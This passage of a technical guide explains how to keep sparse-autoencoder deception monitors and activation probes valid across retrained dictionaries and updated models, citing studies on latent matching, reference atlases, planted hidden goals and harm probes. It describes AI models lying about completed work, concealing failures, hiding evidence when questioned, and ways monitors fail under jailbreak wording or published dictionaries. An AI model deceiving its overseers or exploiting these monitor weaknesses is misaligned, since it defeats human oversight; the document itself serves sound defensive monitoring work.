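Both kinds of matching assign a single new latent to each old one, so neither can represent a split, but optimal transport can. The method comes from the problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. Suvorikova and colleagues treat energy as the goods, and define each latent's energy as its average squared activation, as a share of the total for its dictionary. The transport cost from old latent j to new latent k is 2(1 − q) per unit of energy.

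A transport plan lists how much energy goes from each old latent to each new one. It must use all the energy of each old latent and supply exactly the energy of each new one. The algorithm finds the plan that minimises the transport cost plus a small penalty, which favours spreading the energy out and makes the plan easier to compute.

Suppose latent 4,817 detected 900 of 1,000 deceptive transcripts, and dictionary B splits it into three latents with the same direction. Each new latent fires on a different kind of lie, as strongly as the old one did, and never on the other two kinds.

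| New latent responds to | Transcripts caught | Decoder cosine with 4,817 | Activation similarity q | Share of 4,817's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sales claims | 450 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Lies about completed work | 270 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Bluffing in games | 180 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 20% |

A one-to-one match on directions would have a cosine of 1.00 whichever latent it picked. If it picked the latent for bluffing, the monitor would catch 180 transcripts instead of 900. Matching on activations would pick the latent for false sales claims, but the monitor would still lose half of its cases. Requiring q to be at least 0.7 would make the problem worse by ruling out the other two latents.

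The transport plan divides the old latent's energy among three new latents in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, so the engineers should watch all three. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan recovers these shares when the problem contains only the old latent and its parts. They prove a similar result for absorption, where a narrower latent takes some of a general latent's energy. If it takes 30% in their simplified model, the share the plan assigns to it approaches 30% as the spreading penalty approaches zero. In a full dictionary, the shares are only approximate because other latents compete for the same energy.

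A plan always assigns all of a latent's energy to partners in the new dictionary, even when none of them resembles it. If latent 4,817 disappeared, the plan would divide its energy among unrelated latents, and the shares would still add up to 100%. Engineers therefore need to check each partner's similarity as well as its share. Suvorikova and colleagues score this as the share of a latent's energy that goes to partners above a chosen similarity cut-off. In the example above, the cut-off would have to be below 0.45 to include all three parts.

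### Transport plans on trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method by training five TopK dictionaries of 64 latents, each with a different seed, on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They then compared the dictionaries on stories about animals and stories about family.

One pair of latents from different seeds responded to the words "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The second latent seems to cover nearly everything the first one did and much more. If engineers moved a monitor from the first to the second, they might keep its detections but get many new false alarms. Checking the shares in both directions reveals this risk.

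The shares also depend on the text. In 91 of 120 tests, the share of energy that one latent sent to another differed between animal and family stories. A company that monitors customer chats should therefore match its latents on customer chats rather than on web text.

The overall comparison also depended on the method. Under energy-weighted transport, the dictionaries disagreed more on family stories, by 15 times the standard error of the difference. The difference was 6.9 standard errors with nearest-neighbour matching and only 1.1 with the Hungarian algorithm. The researchers warn that these results don't rank the methods, because each measures a different quantity.

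The comparison was repeated on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The weakest latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total transport cost. The strongest, which together had half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. A latent for a rare kind of lie would have very little energy, so it would probably belong to the group that is hardest to match. The method's confidence intervals can also be too narrow when a few rare documents have a large effect, as they might for such a latent.

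### Whether a match has the same effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents more strictly by removing a latent from the model, separately removing its match from another dictionary, and comparing how each removal changed the model's output. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, so the results may not carry over to language models.

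Li trained five ReLU dictionaries with different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each dictionary, and found their one-to-one matches in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. On 500 new images, Li computed

output error = Σ ‖change from match − change from original‖² / Σ ‖change from original‖²

A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change.

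| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 41% of the pairs above that level at layer 6 of DINOv2 still failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random decoder columns, so the passes are unlikely to be due to chance. In the three settings, only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries. These lower figures are more relevant to a company that expects to replace its dictionary several times.

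Running the rest of the model for every pair is slow, so Li also tested a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents add at the layer where the dictionary sits:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcq

Here c is the decoder cosine, q is the activation similarity, and r is the size of the match's activations relative to the original's. For any r, this error can fall to 0.25 only if c × q is at least 0.87. Two latents that fire on the same tokens but have a decoder cosine of 0.70 have an error of at least 0.51. The usual 0.7 rule is therefore far too lenient for choosing a replacement that should have the same effect.

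The layer check wrongly predicted the output test's result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer check added 0.01 seconds per pair and the full test added 1.08 seconds. But one pair repeatedly passed the layer check and failed the full test, even on new images. Li recommends screening pairs with the layer check and keeping the full test for edits whose final effect matters.

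Li also tried replacing a latent with a combination of several new ones. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs that didn't have both cosines above 0.7, and even a weighted sum of all the new latents passed for at most 11 of them. Splitting therefore explains few of these failures, and a transport plan would probably not have recovered many of the lost latents. But the dictionaries in each comparison were the same size, and splitting should matter more when the new dictionary is larger.

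Li's test is stricter than a monitor requires. A match that fires on the same tokens in the same direction, but at 40% of the original strength, has a layer error of 0.36 and fails the test. Engineers could still use that match in a monitor by lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0.8.

### Dictionaries designed to come out alike

Searching for old latents would be easier if every training run produced the same dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same latents and activations, apart from differences in order and sign.

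The second condition doesn't follow from the first. Suppose two runs learn the same three unit-length directions. Directions u and v are perpendicular, and w lies halfway between them. The first encoder represents the activation u + v by firing u and v, each at strength 1. The second fires only w, at 1.41. Both reconstruct u + v perfectly, but a monitor that reads u flags the activation in the first run and not in the second. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, there is always a second encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

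Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) uses the AbsTopK rule, which allows negative activations. It also has a penalty that pushes the directions of latents likely to fire together towards right angles. Another version, iSAE-ME, computes the activations in five steps instead of one. The researchers trained all the designs with several seeds on Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents and k = 40.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched latents | Overlap of active latents |
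|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The last column is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For TopK, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same. AbsTopK raised this to about 31, but the new penalty lowered it to about 28. On DINOv2, the penalty instead raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

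The five-step encoder made iSAE-ME almost perfectly reproducible on one kind of artificial data, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, it gave the best reconstruction but less overlap than ordinary TopK, although its activation strengths differed less between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. For now, a company that used either version would have to look for its latents again after retraining.

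### Agreement that comes from a shared start

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary more tightly. The method groups the model's activations into clusters and requires each latent's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, though a relaxed version allows small departures. Fel and colleagues reported that dictionaries trained this way agreed with each other more than ordinary ones did.

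Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the agreement came from the starting point. Every run used the same cluster centres, and each latent started exactly on one of them, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To test this explanation, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions. They measured the distance between dictionaries as 1 minus the average cosine of matched latents, so lower values mean better agreement.

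| Design | Distance on DINOv2 | Distance on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With a shared start, the ordinary SAE agreed better than the archetypal one, so the restriction on directions wasn't needed for the agreement. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts. The average distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The restriction therefore seemed to slow convergence.

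The evidence is narrow. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, the language experiment used one layer of one small model, and the researchers didn't try other training settings. They also developed *Aligned Training*, a rival method. Fel and colleagues varied the order of the training data, so their results show some robustness to that order, but don't show that runs with different starting points reach the same dictionary.

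The shared seed of the first Gemma Scope collection causes the same problem. Another group reported good matches between dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

A shared seed can create agreement between two dictionaries. Suppose latent 4,817 starts in the same random direction in both, and training turns it by 33 degrees in each, but in unrelated ways. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between the two results is about cos²(33°) = 0.70. The latent would count as shared although training had moved it differently in each run. With separate seeds, the two directions would have started almost perpendicular, so a high cosine would be evidence that something in the data had led both runs to a similar direction.

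Starting dictionary B from A's weights can still be useful, because the monitor may then need only small changes. But evidence that the latent represents a real concept has to come from runs with other seeds.

### Dictionaries built from pooled latents

Gerasimov and colleagues combine the two ideas by using independent runs to choose a starting point. They trained several dictionaries with different seeds, pooled all the latents, and removed near-duplicates. They then estimated how often each remaining latent reappears in other runs, initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and trained it briefly.

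The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard benchmarks. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations much less accurately. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough to fill the new dictionary mostly with stable latents. The final training made some latents less reproducible again, perhaps because less stable directions also help with reconstruction.

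This method gives a company better evidence for its latents than a shared seed does, but it requires several training runs. It could also remove the latent that the company wants to keep. If latent 4,817 detects a rare kind of lie but reappears in only a fifth of runs, more reproducible latents may replace it. Engineers could add it to the new dictionary by hand, but they would need to justify that choice with tests on confirmed lies.

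### One reference dictionary for many models

If the model hasn't changed, the company can keep running dictionary A for its monitor and use B only for research. An updated model makes this harder, because a frozen latent can respond differently to the new activations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a fixed dictionary, called an atlas, that researchers can apply to models it wasn't trained on.

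An atlas is built from the activations of a panel of four chat models run on the same text. A single encoder takes all four models' activations at once and produces one list of 65,536 latents, z_A. Each panel model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from z_A. After training, the encoder, the panel decoders and the latents' labels stay frozen.

To audit a new model, the researchers run it and the panel on the same text. They fit only one new matrix, D, so that

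h ≈ D z_A

Here h is the new model's activation. Column j of D shows how the new model represents whatever latent j responds to. The indices and labels therefore stay the same for every new model, so nobody has to match latents.

But the atlas latents' activations come entirely from the panel models as they process the text, not from the new model. If two versions of a model write the same false sentence, one as a lie and the other by mistake, the panel models process identical text and the atlas latents activate identically. An atlas latent for deception could detect text that the panel models represent as deceptive, but it could not by itself distinguish a lie from an error.

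Anything specific to the new model has to appear in what the atlas fails to reconstruct:

residual = h − D z_A

Wu and Che train a second, smaller SAE on this residual. Its latents can represent concepts that the atlas lacks, but they are new for each model and have no labels at first. A monitor built on them has the usual replacement problem.

### What the atlas found

Wu and Che used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral 7B and another without Qwen2.5 7B, then applied each atlas to the model it had left out. The atlases left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31–53% for models used to build an atlas. Qwen's figure was 53% when it was included, so leaving it out accounts for part of the gap.

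The researchers then fine-tuned each left-out model to pursue one of three planted goals: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, or bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the goal than on control transcripts. In all six runs, a latent for the planted goal ranked first. On Mistral, the best such latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on a pair of models.

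Suppressing the top six residual directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. Suppression could also make the answers generic, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a repair.

These results show that the residual can isolate a behaviour that the panel lacks. They are weaker evidence that it can help find an unknown behaviour, because Wu and Che knew which prompts would bring out each goal, and the goals were artificial and conspicuous. An auditor looking for occasional deception would first have to find transcripts that contain it.

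Wu and Che's second example had no planted goal. They found residual latents in Qwen related to emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing these latents reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order arguments on another set from 100% to 42%. They scored the answers with an automated rubric. They warn that the finding depends on the panel, because a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have absorbed the same latents into the atlas.

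### The costs of a fixed dictionary

A fixed dictionary makes audits comparable, but it also carries the same gaps into each one. If dictionary A has no latent for lies about completed work, every audit that relies on A will miss them, and the consistent results may look reassuring. The residual channel fills only some of these gaps. A behaviour that all the panel models share becomes part of the atlas, so it doesn't stand out. If all four flatter their users, for instance, the residual may not reveal that the new model does too.

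An atlas also requires the company to run four extra models on every text it checks, which would take a lot of compute for a monitor in daily use. As new models diverge from the panel, the atlas will probably explain less of their activations and leave more to the unlabelled residual. Publishing a reference dictionary may also help someone evade a monitor built on it.

A company could limit these costs by keeping its reference dictionary for several years, then running the old and new versions together for a while before switching. The old results would remain comparable with each other, and the company could use the overlap to see how the new results differ.

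### An acceptance test for the new monitor

Before the company switches, it should run the old and new monitors on the same labelled cases. The engineers first choose the new latents by any of the methods above. They then set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate on a separate set of honest replies. Otherwise, the new monitor might catch more lies only because it flags more replies overall. They also decide in advance how much recall they will accept losing for each kind of lie.

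Suppose the test set contains 1,000 confirmed deceptive transcripts:

| | New monitor flags | New monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor flags | 820 | 80 |
| Old monitor misses | 50 | 50 |

Recall falls from 90% to 87%. Only the 130 transcripts on which the monitors disagree contribute to this change. With b cases caught only by the old monitor, c caught only by the new one, and n cases in total, the standard error of the difference is

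√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The company might accept such a loss in return for a better dictionary.

Reviewers should read the 130 disagreements before the new monitor replaces the old one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 transcripts contain lies about completed work. The old monitor caught 90 of these, but the new one catches only 30 of the same 90 and none of the other ten. On all other lies, the new monitor catches 840, up from 810. The overall detection rate falls by only 3 points, but the rate for lies about completed work falls from 90% to 30%. The engineers can look for another latent that catches the missed cases, then repeat the test on fresh transcripts.

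The company should compare false alarms in the same way. Two monitors that each flag 10 of 10,000 honest replies may flag entirely different ones. If the new monitor's false alarms all involve replies about fraud prevention, customers who ask about that subject will face more reviews than before.

Labelled cases can't cover everything, so both monitors should also run on recent unlabelled replies. Reviewers read the replies that only one monitor flags, along with a random sample of those that neither flags. The random sample is needed because two dictionaries trained on similar data may have the same gaps, which comparing the monitors' flags would never reveal.

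If the new monitor fails on only one kind of lie and the model hasn't changed, the company can keep the old monitor running for that kind and use the new one for the rest. It has to preserve dictionary A and its exact software versions for as long as the old monitor runs.

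## Supervised probes as a substitute for latents

A company can train a supervised probe to detect deception instead of searching each new dictionary for a deception latent. Training the probe requires labelled examples of deception but no dictionary.

### Why the same data give the same probe

The usual probe is logistic regression on the activation h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns any score u into a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the text is deceptive. The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

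loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·h_i + b))) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

N is the number of examples, and y_i is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The first term grows when the probe scores examples wrongly. The second term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With λ above zero, this loss is strictly convex in w, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. If two values of w tied for the lowest loss, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss, so only one w can be best. Any solver run to convergence will find it, whatever the seed. SAE training isn't guaranteed to reach the same solution from every seed, because its loss has many local optima.

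This argument depends on the penalty. If h has 4,096 entries and the company has only 600 examples, some direction will almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, doubling a w that separates them would always lower the loss, so no best w would exist and the result would depend on when the solver stopped.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of probe. A small neural network has local optima. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, leaves the loss convex but not strictly convex, so two inputs that always have the same value can split their weight in any proportion. Anthropic's contrastive probes also need no seed, because each is just one average subtracted from another.

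An audit is easy to repeat because the answer is fixed. An auditor who has the activations, the labels and λ can recompute w without access to the model. At two bytes per number, 10,000 stored activations with 4,096 entries each take up about 82 megabytes, while a dictionary with 65,536 latents for the same model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes.

### How the labels and the model shape the probe

Training a probe can produce the same wrong direction every time. Suppose an activation has only two entries, one for deception and one for sales talk, and the company's only confirmed examples of lying are false sales claims.

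| Example | Activation | In the first training set | Score from the first probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply about something else | (0, 0) | Yes | Lowest |
| False sales claim | (1, 1) | Yes | Highest |
| Honest sales reply | (0, 1) | No | Halfway |
| Lie about completed work | (1, 0) | No | Halfway |

The first probe gives both entries equal weight, so it can't distinguish an honest sales reply from a lie about completed work. If the company adds equal numbers of the last two kinds of example, w turns towards the deception entry alone. Fitting a probe to a fresh sample of labelled cases is therefore the closest equivalent of retraining a dictionary with a new seed. If the new probe flags different replies from the original, the original finding depended on the particular examples used to fit the probe.

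The probe's direction also depends on how the model arranges its activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift connects their final hidden states. A probe trained on one model can then fail on the other, even though the information it needs is still there.

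For example, a probe with w = (1, 0) gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 3. If the second model's activations are the first model's rotated by 45 degrees, the same input produces (1.41, 2.83), and the old probe's score falls to 1.41. Rotating the probe as well gives w = (0.71, 0.71) and restores the score of 3. The rotated probe needs both entries where the original used only one, so a probe restricted to a few entries may work in one model and fail in an equivalent one.

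After a real update, nobody knows the exact map, so the company has to refit the probe on new activations. Lee and Kondor report moving safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, without labels for Mistral, by aligning only the directions that a set of probes can detect. Their proof covers the last hidden state, but most monitors read an earlier layer.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Probes on raw activations would be a poor substitute for latents if latents detected much more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The tests used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and public Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

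For each task, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, to raw activations. All of them read only the last token.

The study tested whether adding SAE probes to the existing baselines improved performance. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data, then measured that method's AUROC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

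Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help most when data were poor, because a few meaningful inputs should leave less room for overfitting. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

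Latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A deception latent chosen on English transcripts could similarly fail on transcripts in other languages.

### How pooling changed the result

Bricken and colleagues earlier found a small advantage for latents when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method and found that the result depended heavily on the baseline.

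| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the last token and a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

The learned weighting, called attention pooling, lets the baseline use the whole text too. Much of the apparent advantage of latents came from comparing a method that uses every token with one that uses only the last. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop in the last row may reflect only a few tasks. The loss for attention pooling also isn't convex, so a single best solution is no longer guaranteed.

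*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, reports a more favourable result for SAEs. Tillman and Mossing used a version of GPT-4o and a TopK dictionary of about 512,000 latents, which they had fine-tuned on chat transcripts. The four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. The harassment and violence tasks used 2,610 passages labelled by experts.

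Probes on the maximum activations of 1,000 latents generally outperformed probes on the raw activation at the last token. Film reviews were an exception when labelled data were scarce, perhaps because the last token already summarizes the sentiment. Taking the maximum of each entry in the raw activation h over all tokens made the raw probe worse, probably because a single entry rarely has just one meaning.

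Tillman and Mossing didn't report an attention-pooled baseline, so it's unclear from their result whether the gain came from using latents or from reading the whole text. They also tested "prompted probing", which adds a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activation after the question. This method needed the least labelled data and performed about as well as SAE probes when data were plentiful. It requires extra computation for every check, and combining it with latents improved performance only a little further.

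When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, the SAE probes generalized worse than raw probes that had scored similarly on English. They recommend SAE probes mainly to teams that have the resources to train a dictionary but can't run extra prompts while monitoring. Questioning the monitored model is also risky when testing for deception, because a deceptive model might recognize the question and conceal the evidence.

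### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested a task closer to the company's needs. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. According to online notes on their post, the new prompts used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) that the probes hadn't seen.

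The team had hoped that a probe on a few latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, but the SAE probes did worse than linear probes on raw activations, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe as "really good and cheap". Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These negative results apply to the dictionaries available at the time. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was too small to distinguish from chance. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that future SAEs will help with monitoring where current ones don't.

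### Where latents helped

Latents were more useful for finding problems in the data. One of the 113 tasks used CoLA, a public collection of sentences labeled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585 fired on ungrammatical text, and when its activation conflicted with a label, the label often looked wrong. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

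Kantamneni and colleagues trained their classifiers on the original labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the single latent gave the correct answer more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. A classifier with one input is probably less able to learn the labellers' mistakes. Across all the sentences, however, the three methods were about equally accurate.

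Another latent revealed a shortcut in a task of recognizing ChatGPT-written text. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A company whose honest and deceptive transcripts came from different sources could easily build a similar shortcut into its own training set.

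The researchers later found both problems using ordinary logistic regression as well. To find the punctuation shortcut, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens and checked where it scored highest. Latents still have a practical advantage because public sites already store their labels and examples. A dictionary can also suggest several separate patterns, while a probe gives one combined score.

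### Why a probe on latents still needs its dictionary

A probe on latents replaces h with z, the list of latent activations:

score = Σ w_j z_j + b

Each weight corresponds to an index in one dictionary, so the old weights no longer apply after retraining. Engineers can refit all the weights from stored examples without matching any latents, which is an advantage over a monitor that relies on one chosen latent. But the new probe uses different latents and may miss different lies, so the SAE's seed still affects the result.

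Tillman and Mossing tested a variant that avoids this dependence. They trained a probe on the encoder's scores before the function σ set most of them to zero. At a single token, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, so the whole probe reduces to one direction in h. Engineers could keep that direction and discard the dictionary. They could not do so if the probe used the scores after σ, or if the monitor took each latent's maximum over many tokens.

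A probe on latents can also change its decision when someone presents the same request differently. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained probes on latents to recognize harmful prompts, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and kept 300 for testing. They then froze the probes and thresholds and altered the test prompts in six ways.

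| Change to the prompt | Gemma decisions that changed | Llama decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text added in front | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Competing task added in front | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper, such as "Prompt:" | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| A noncritical word replaced | 4.6% | 5.5% |

AUROC stayed above 0.90 throughout, so it gave little warning of these changes. Some of the changed decisions corrected earlier errors, and the probes already missed 23.3% and 33.3% of the harmful prompts in their unaltered form. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe on raw activations would have been steadier.

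Because the probe is linear, engineers can trace each change exactly:

change in score = Σ w_j × (change in z_j)

Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.50 above the threshold. A format wrapper changes three latents by −0.6, +0.4 and +0.1, and their weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. The score changes by −0.48 − 0.20 + 0.03 = −0.65, so the prompt now falls 0.15 below the threshold and passes.

A small number of latents caused many of the probes' errors. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that responded strongly and in a consistent direction to several altered versions. Restoring these latents to their original values in other altered versions removed about 72% of the probes' errors. The full probes used 415 and 862 latents.

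The size of the original margin also mattered. Mei and Ma combined it with the effects of the selected latents to rank prompts by their risk of repeated failure, with an AUROC of 0.935 for Gemma and 0.958 for Llama. The ranking used the correct labels, which a monitor in daily use doesn't have. A company could still apply the method to its validation cases, and put each case into several formats before setting a threshold.

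### Probes against the model's own refusals

A probe on raw activations doesn't depend on a dictionary, but it may still add nothing to simpler safeguards. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harmfulness from the activations of 15 chat models. "Latent" in their title means internal activations, and they didn't use SAEs.

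Their main test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, while some harmless ones sounded alarming, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as that model refused.

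The table gives the median results when the monitors read the end of the user's instruction. The researchers trained the first four monitors on the same 2,000 examples per class.

| Detector | Reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
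| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32.1% |

The linear probe did about as well as the model's own refusals and the sentence-embedding classifier, which uses a small separate model to turn the text into a vector. On ordinary test prompts, the activation monitors had all reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. A company could have learned almost nothing from that figure about how its probe would handle misleading wording.

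Monitors could catch more when they read the last token before the reply. At that position, Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts. But its advantage seemed to come from detecting that the model was about to refuse. A monitor that relies on this can't catch harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones a company most needs to catch.

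To tell the two signals apart, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, they calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Here π_AB is the probability that, among prompts on which the models disagreed, A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered. π_BA is the same for B. Suppose both monitors respond only to the prompt and rank prompts identically. Then if π_AB is 0.7, π_BA must be 0.3, and Π is zero. If each monitor instead follows its own model's decisions, both probabilities might be 0.7, and Π is 0.4.

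For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct estimate of whether the model would begin with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. On the misleading prompts, every monitor that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. More training examples labelled for harm also made the linear probe before the reply depend less on the model's decision, and its advantage disappeared.

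Part of Latent Guard's advantage came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for listed phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Correct labels would raise the refusals' score and reduce Latent Guard's advantage.

At the end of the instruction, the linear probe with 2,000 examples per class ranked harmful requests with persuasive wording better than the sentence-embedding classifier did in all 15 models. It also did very well when the researchers set its threshold using only harmless prompts that sounded alarming. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, compared with about 4% for the refusals.

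The study doesn't rule out better probes. It tested only two token positions and no attention pooling, and it set each threshold using about 24 harmless prompts. It also concerns harmful requests, where a probe can be compared with the model's visible refusals. A lie has no such visible signal, so the result doesn't show that a deception probe is useless. The company should still check whether a classifier that reads only the reply catches as many lies at the same false-alarm rate.

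### Using latents to search and probes to monitor

These results support using a dictionary to find behaviour worth monitoring, then training a probe on raw activations to monitor it. Suppose a latent labelled "concealing failures" fires on several transcripts in which a company's model claims to have run tests it never ran. Reviewers read the transcripts, define the behaviour, and use that definition to collect confirmed cases and honest controls for the probe.

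The reviewers can't take all their training examples from transcripts that the latent flagged. If a narrower latent has absorbed false claims about database backups, the flagged transcripts won't include those cases, and the probe may learn to miss them too. A random sample of unflagged transcripts and a search of the logs for failed commands would help find these missing cases. The final test cases should come from a separate collection, and the probe needs the same checks as a deception latent.

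The company stores the texts, labels, activations, λ and the train-test split, and records the layer, token positions and threshold. With these records, it has a defined response to each kind of change.

| Event | Monitor on one latent | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary changes | Find and validate the latent again | No change |
| The model changes | Retest the latent and its threshold | Refit the probe, reset its threshold and retest it |
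| Reviewers find a new kind of lie | Search for another latent | Label examples and refit the probe |

Refitting a probe after a model update is straightforward for properties of the text, such as whether a prompt asks for a weapon. Deception is harder because the old model wrote the stored lies. When the new model reads them, its activations may represent false statements by someone else. The company needs some confirmed lies from the new model before it can rely on the refitted probe.

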